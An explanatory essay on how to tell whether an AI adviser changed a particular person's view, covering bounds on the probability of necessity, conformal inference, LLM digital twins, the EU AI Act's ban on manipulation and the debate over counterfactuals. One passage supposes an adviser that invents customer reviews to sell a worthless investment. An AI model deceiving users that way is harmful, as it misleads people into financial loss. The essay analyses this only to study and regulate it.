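Suppose Maria talks to the adviser and then agrees that the road charge would reduce traffic. A randomised trial can show the adviser's average effect on people who share Maria's measured characteristics. We need to know that average effect beforehand, for instance to decide whether people like Maria should use the adviser.

After Maria talks with the adviser, we may also want to know whether she endorses the claim because of that conversation. The answer depends on what she would have said on that occasion without the adviser. A trial doesn't show this, but it can put bounds on the probability that she would have rejected the claim.

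### The probability of necessity

In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2000) define the probability of necessity as the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without its supposed cause, given that both did occur. In Maria's case, it is the chance that someone who endorsed the claim after advice would have rejected it without the advice.

In the earlier example, 40 per cent of people endorse the claim without the adviser and 45 per cent endorse it with the adviser. Out of 100 people who get advice, 45 endorse the claim. At most 40 of those 45 would have endorsed it without the adviser, so at least 5 of them, or 11 per cent, would not have. But 60 of the 100 would have rejected the claim without the adviser, and all 45 endorsers could be among those 60. The probability of necessity is therefore between 11 and 100 per cent.

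With μ₀ for the share who endorse the claim alone and μ₁ for the share who endorse it with the adviser, the bounds are:

lowest probability of necessity = max(0, μ₁ − μ₀) / μ₁

highest probability of necessity = min(μ₁, 1 − μ₀) / μ₁

The table applies them to the whole population, to the two halves from the last section, and to a claim the adviser made up, which hardly anyone would believe without the adviser.

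| Group or claim | Endorse alone | Endorse with the adviser | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40% | 45% | 11 to 100% |
| First half | 20% | 50% | 60 to 100% |
| Second half | 60% | 40% | 0 to 100% |
| Invented claim | 1% | 20% | 95 to 100% |

If Maria belongs to the first half, she probably wouldn't have endorsed the claim on her own. If she endorses the invented claim, we can be nearly certain she wouldn't have done so on her own. Group data can therefore support a strong conclusion about one person when the outcome is rare without the adviser.

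When the adviser raises endorsement, the lower bound on the probability of necessity is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, μ₁/μ₀. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible if the relative risk is above 2, which guarantees a probability of necessity above 50 per cent. They call this rule conservative because the probability can also exceed 50 per cent when the relative risk is lower. The probability equals the lower bound only if the adviser moves nobody away from the claim.

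Kuroki (2012) showed in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* that measured characteristics can narrow the range. When we split people into the two halves, we found that the adviser moved at least 15 per cent of everyone towards the claim. Since 45 per cent of everyone endorses it, at least a third of the endorsers would not have done so alone. This raises the lower bound from 11 to 33 per cent, even if we don't know which half Maria is in. Knowing how the adviser works can also help. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses partial information about causes and effects to rule out some possible pairings of answers.

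But these probabilities always describe a group, and Maria belongs to many groups. Suppose that the first half is made up equally of people who trust AI, whose endorsement rises from 10 to 60 per cent, and people who distrust it, whose endorsement rises from 30 to 40 per cent. The lower bound is then 83 per cent if Maria trusts AI and 25 per cent if she distrusts it. The 60 per cent figure was correct for the half as a whole, but someone who knew that she distrusted AI would have no good reason to apply it to her.

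### People who chose to consult the adviser

In a trial, a computer selects who gets advice. If Maria chose to consult the adviser, she may differ from the average participant. Tian and Pearl show that researchers can account for this difference by combining trial data with data on people who chose for themselves whether to consult the adviser.

Suppose 50 out of 100 people choose to consult the adviser, and 35 of them endorse the claim. Of the other 50, 10 endorse it. The trial shows that 40 of the 100 would endorse the claim if nobody had advice. Ten of those 40 didn't consult the adviser, so the other 30 must be among the 50 who did.

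At least 5 of the 35 endorsers would therefore have rejected the claim without the adviser. At most 20 would have, because only 20 of all the people who consulted the adviser would have rejected it without advice. For someone who chose to consult the adviser and now endorses the claim, the probability of necessity is between 14 and 57 per cent. The upper bound from the trial by itself was 100 per cent.

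The calculation requires that both sets of data come from the same population and concern the same adviser. It also assumes that people's answers don't depend on whether they chose the advice or a researcher assigned it to them.

### A decision someone "would not have otherwise taken"

Whether an AI adviser changed a particular person's mind can matter legally. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must make people considerably less able to make an informed decision, leading them to one "that they would not have otherwise taken", and must cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

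The consolidated version in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this text is still current. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added prohibitions on AI-generated sexual images to Article 5 but did not change this one.

The article, read literally, requires a regulator to know what a person would have decided otherwise. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set a more practical standard by requiring a "plausible causal link" between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The effects don't need to have fully materialised, as long as an objective assessment indicates that they are likely or that the system is capable of producing them. The guidelines borrow this approach from EU consumer law, where it is enough to show that a commercial practice is likely to affect an average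 consumer's decision.

Group evidence suits this standard well. Suppose an adviser invents customer reviews to sell a worthless investment. In a trial, 8 per cent of people who talk to it invest, compared with 2 per cent of people who talk to the same adviser without the invented reviews. At least 6 of every 8 people who invested after hearing the invented reviews would not have done so without them. The comparison should be with an honest version of the adviser rather than with no adviser, because the article is about what the technique causes.

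The trial doesn't show that the technique was manipulative or that it impaired anyone's ability to decide. An honest adviser with a good argument could also raise investment by 6 percentage points, and the guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from the prohibition. Proving manipulation or impairment requires other evidence, such as the text of the conversations.

The trial also can't identify the investors who would have kept their money. This matters little for a ban or a fine, but a lot if one investor sues for compensation. The guidelines leave such claims to other EU and national laws. If a court requires only that causation be more likely than not, the 75 per cent figure could be enough to prove causation for every investor. The court might then compensate as many as 2 in every 8 for a decision they would have made anyway.

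Under the guidelines, authorities should normally consider the effect on an "average" individual within the targeted group. This test could miss an adviser that strongly affects only 2 per cent of its users. The guidelines partly address this by allowing authorities to examine the effect on specific individuals when manipulation is highly personalised or harms particular vulnerable groups. In one of their examples, a well-being chatbot encourages excessive exercise, and some users can reasonably be expected to follow the advice and suffer a heart attack or other serious harm. The chatbot can fall under the prohibition even if most users would ignore the advice.

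### Predicting the missing answer

Some researchers try to fill in the missing answer with a prediction. Suppose Maria rated her support for the charge at 45 before the conversation and at 60 after it. In the population from the earlier examples, where first and later answers correlate at 0.8, the best prediction of her later answer without the adviser is 46. The adviser then seems to have raised her support by 14 points.

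But 46 is only the average answer for people who start at 45, and their individual answers have a standard deviation of 15. A causal forest's estimates are also averages.

*Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (2021), by Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès, proposes a method that takes this variation into account by giving a range for each person's missing answer. In a simple version, the researcher builds a prediction model with some of the control group and measures its errors on the rest. The researcher then makes the ranges wide enough to include 95 per cent of those remaining people's answers. Because a computer assigned people to the groups at random, the ranges should also include about 95 per cent of the unassisted answers missing from the adviser group. This works even if the model is poor, although the ranges will then be wider.

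Without the adviser, Maria might have answered anywhere from about 17 to 75, so the adviser's effect on her could be anywhere from −15 to +43 points. Recruiting more people would hardly narrow this range, because it comes from differences among people who start at 45.

The 95 per cent also applies to participants in general. The ranges may include the missing answer less often for people whose assisted answers are unusually high. This depends on how each person's assisted and unassisted answers are related, which the trial doesn't show.

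The method is more informative about extreme cases. Suppose another participant, Tom, goes from 5 to 90. The range for his unassisted answer is 0 to 43, so the adviser seems to have raised his support by at least 47 points. A researcher should be careful if they noticed Tom only because his change was the largest of a thousand. The ranges will be wrong for about 50 of the thousand, and Tom may be one of them. He might have misread the scale the first time, for example. Checking whether anyone in the control group made a similar jump would help.

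### Language models that simulate a particular person

In this field, a digital twin is a language model that has information about a real person and answers questions as that person would. A researcher could ask Maria's twin the question about the road charge without giving it any advice, and treat its response as Maria's unassisted answer.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published the data for many of these experiments in *Twin-2K-500*. They asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and other characteristics. Participants later answered some of the questions again, which showed how consistent their answers were. Accuracy is one minus the average error as a share of the answer scale or, for yes/no questions, the share of matching answers. People's earlier answers predicted their later ones with 81.7 per cent accuracy, compared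 with about 72 per cent for the twins.

A figure of 72 per cent is less impressive when compared with much cruder predictions. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on people from the same sample and put the same questions to their twins. The table shows the accuracy of the twins and of three alternatives, what that accuracy would mean on a scale from 0 to 100, and how well the predictions correlated with people's actual answers.

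| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average error on a 0-100 scale | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 25 points | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 25 points | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 27 points | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 37 points | 0.001 |

The twins were hardly more accurate than a model that knew nothing about the person. An error of 25 points is about twice the average effect in most of the persuasion experiments described earlier. The twins did better on correlation, which measures whether they gave higher answers for people who gave higher answers, but 0.197 is still low. Peng and colleagues also found that the twins relied on stereotypes, were too rational, and differed from one another less than the real people did.

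We can use the correlation to calculate how much a twin would help us predict Maria's answer. If a twin's predictions correlate with people's answers at 0.197, and those answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard deviation left after using the prediction is 24.5. A 95 per cent range would then extend 48 points in each direction, covering nearly the whole scale, compared with 29 points in each direction for the range based on her first answer. In this example, asking Maria about the road charge once beforehand is much more useful than asking her 500 questions about other things.

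An earlier project reported better results. Its twins of about 1,000 people, based on two-hour interviews, predicted answers to a large US survey about 85 per cent as accurately as people's own earlier answers did. Peng and colleagues point out that this project calculated correlations across questions for each person, not across people for each question. Nearly everyone agrees with some statements and disagrees with others, so a twin can get a high correlation across questions just by reproducing these common answers.

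Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found that digital twins can reproduce average effects while providing little information about which people differ from the average. Newer models and more information about each person improved some results, but not reliably. They explain that shuffling the simulated answers among the participants wouldn't change the average effect or the distribution of answers. The shuffled set would look just as realistic but contain no information about Maria. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires, where low average error often came from predictions close to a typical person's score.

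### Why realistic answers can give the wrong effect

To estimate the adviser's effect on Maria, a simulation has to predict the difference between her answer with the adviser and her answer without it. If it overestimates both answers by 10 points, the errors cancel and its estimate of the effect is exactly right. A simulation that underestimates her unassisted answer by 5 points and overestimates her assisted answer by 5 is closer on both answers, but it overestimates the effect by 10 points.

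In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested whether this happens in practice. They used data from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries either saw one of 11 messages about climate change or were in a control group. Three language models received a profile of each person and predicted that person's beliefs, support for policies and environmental action. Li and Ji compared these predictions with those of two ordinary statistical models that used the same information.

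| | Average error in a person's answer | Error in the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Statistical models | 23.0 to 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The language models predicted people's answers almost as well as the statistical models did, but their errors in estimating the treatment effects were about twice as large. In the countries where the language models' answers were more realistic, their estimates of the effects were hardly more accurate (rank correlation of 0.10).

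Choosing the most realistic simulation could even make the estimated effects less accurate. Li and Ji chose the instructions that gave the most accurate answers for the control group, as a researcher without experimental results would have to do. Those instructions increased the error in the estimated effects in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For one model's predictions of environmental action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

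One reason is that the models linked people's actions too closely to their beliefs. The correlation between the two was 0.11 among the real participants and 0.39 in the simulated answers. An adviser that changes people's beliefs but not their actions would therefore appear to change both in the simulation.

Li and Ji tested small, older models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), and better models may make smaller errors. But *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) found substantial bias with the newer GPT-5.4, which was given each participant's full profile. That test used two experiments of 600 people each, which compared opt-in and opt-out requests for organ donation or green energy.

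Suppose a future simulator made no such errors, and its answers matched the distribution of real answers for every type of person, with and without the adviser. As Laudy (2026) explains in *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, it still wouldn't show how the adviser affected Maria. Researchers can compare its assisted answers with the adviser group's and its unassisted answers with the control group's, but they can't check whether it pairs the two answers correctly for the same person.

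For example, a simulator might add random variation with a standard deviation of 15 points to each predicted answer. If it uses the same random number for a person's assisted and unassisted answers, the adviser has the same simulated effect on everyone with the same characteristics. If it uses separate random numbers, the effects on these people have a standard deviation of about 21 points. Both versions fit the trial data equally well, so the number of people the adviser seems to have strongly influenced depends on which version the programmer chose.

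### Is there a fact about the missing answer?

So far, we have assumed that Maria would have given some definite answer without the adviser, even though nobody can observe it. The statistician Philip Dawid challenged this kind of assumption in *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals* (2000). He uses the term "fatalism" for the assumption that each person's response to every treatment is fixed before anyone chooses a treatment. No experiment could confirm this assumption, and Dawid argues that we don't need it to make decisions.

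Dawid distinguishes asking whether an aspirin will help my headache from asking whether my headache went away because I took one. To decide whether to take the aspirin, I only need to know how likely the headache is to go away with it and without it. Trials estimate both probabilities, and I don't need to know whether a headache that goes away with aspirin would also have gone away without it.

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl dispute this in *Personalized Decision Making* (2023). In their invented example, a trial finds that a drug raises survival from 21 to 49 per cent among both men and women. Outside the trial, people choose whether to take it. Out of 100 men, 70 take the drug and 49 of them survive. The other 30 don't take it, and 21 of them survive.

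The trial shows that 49 of the 100 men would survive if they all took the drug. The 70 who choose it account for all 49 survivors, so none of the other 30 would survive on it. The drug would therefore kill the 21 of those 30 who live without it. The same reasoning shows that it would kill none of the women, whose choices and results differ from the men's. Mueller and Pearl conclude that individual counterfactuals provide information missing from the trial's averages, and that this information should affect who gets the drug.

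Dawid and Stephen Senn replied in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) that this approach is dangerously misguided. They hold that doctors should choose a treatment by comparing the outcomes they expect from each option for patients with the same known characteristics.

The example offers some support for their view. The survival rate is 49 per cent if all the men take the drug, 21 per cent if none do, and 70 per cent if they choose for themselves. We can see from these three ordinary averages that letting the men choose is best, without calculating how many the drug would kill. The data on people's own choices are valuable, but a doctor can use them without asking what would have happened to any particular patient.

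For an AI adviser, the dispute partly depends on what we care about. If a city council cares only about how many people end up supporting the charge, it doesn't matter which assisted answer is paired with which unassisted answer. Worlds A and D from the last section, which had the same answers paired differently, would be equally good or bad. But someone who thinks it matters in itself whether an adviser changes people's minds would much prefer world A, where everyone moved by 2 points, to world D, where one person moved by 42 and another by 38 in the opposite direction. That preference makes sense only if there is a fact about what each person would have answered alone.

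Deciding who is responsible also requires asking whether the adviser changed a particular person's mind. An investor's claim for compensation, for example, is about whether the adviser caused a loss that has already happened. Dawid accepts that such questions differ from decisions about treatment, and he later worked with David Faigman and Stephen Fienberg on how courts could use bounds on the probability of causation.

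### When the unassisted answer is a spread of answers

Maria's unassisted answer might depend on chance, or on details so small that nobody could specify them. For example, she may support the charge if she first thinks about buses stuck in traffic, but oppose it if a bill arrives while she is thinking.

The order in which people consider things can influence even experts. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and other people a series of moral dilemmas in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 follow-up, order effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue. They were also no smaller after a delay in which participants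 were encouraged to reflect.

Those experiments compared groups, so they don't show which philosophers would have answered differently. But they make it doubtful that there is always a single conclusion Maria would have reached alone. The repeated kidney questions and the retest by Toubia and colleagues are consistent with this doubt, but they don't prove that chance is involved, because people might have changed their answers for definite reasons that the researchers didn't measure.

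If the unassisted answer is a spread of possible answers, we can restate the individual effect as a shift in that spread:

individual effect = mean of Maria's possible assisted answers − mean of her possible unassisted answers

Suppose that when Maria thinks alone, she is equally likely to consider congestion first and end at 60 or to consider the cost first and end at 40. Her mean unassisted answer is 50. If the adviser always brings up congestion first and she always ends at 60, it has raised her mean answer by 10 points. On any one occasion, though, it may have raised her answer by 20 points or not changed it at all.

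The adviser could also change the spread of Maria's answers without changing their mean. If it always presented both considerations together and Maria always settled on 50, this formula would give an effect of zero, even though the adviser had made her answer much more predictable. A full description of the effect therefore has to compare the spreads as well as the means.

For a yes/no view, the adviser shifts the probability that Maria endorses the claim. A rise in endorsement from 40 to 45 per cent might then mean that everyone's probability rose by 5 percentage points. We ruled out such a small shift in everybody earlier only because we assumed that each person had a definite answer in both conditions.

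Chance can also make the probability of necessity misleading. Suppose Maria has a 40 per cent probability of endorsing the claim whether or not she consults the adviser, so the adviser has no effect on her. She consults it and happens to endorse the claim. If her answer without the adviser would have been independent of this one, there is a 60 per cent chance that she would have rejected the claim. It would still be wrong to say that the adviser changed her mind, and the restated effect is correctly zero.

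Under this new definition, the average effect is the mean of everyone's shifts, so we can still estimate it by comparing randomised groups. Maria's shift is still hard to measure, because we would need her answer to the same question many times with the adviser and many times without it, and she would remember the earlier conversations.

How much this matters depends on how settled her view was. If Maria had rejected the claim twenty times over the past year and then endorsed it straight after talking to the adviser, we would have good reason to think the conversation changed her mind. If she had gone back and forth all year, there might be no definite answer to whether it did.
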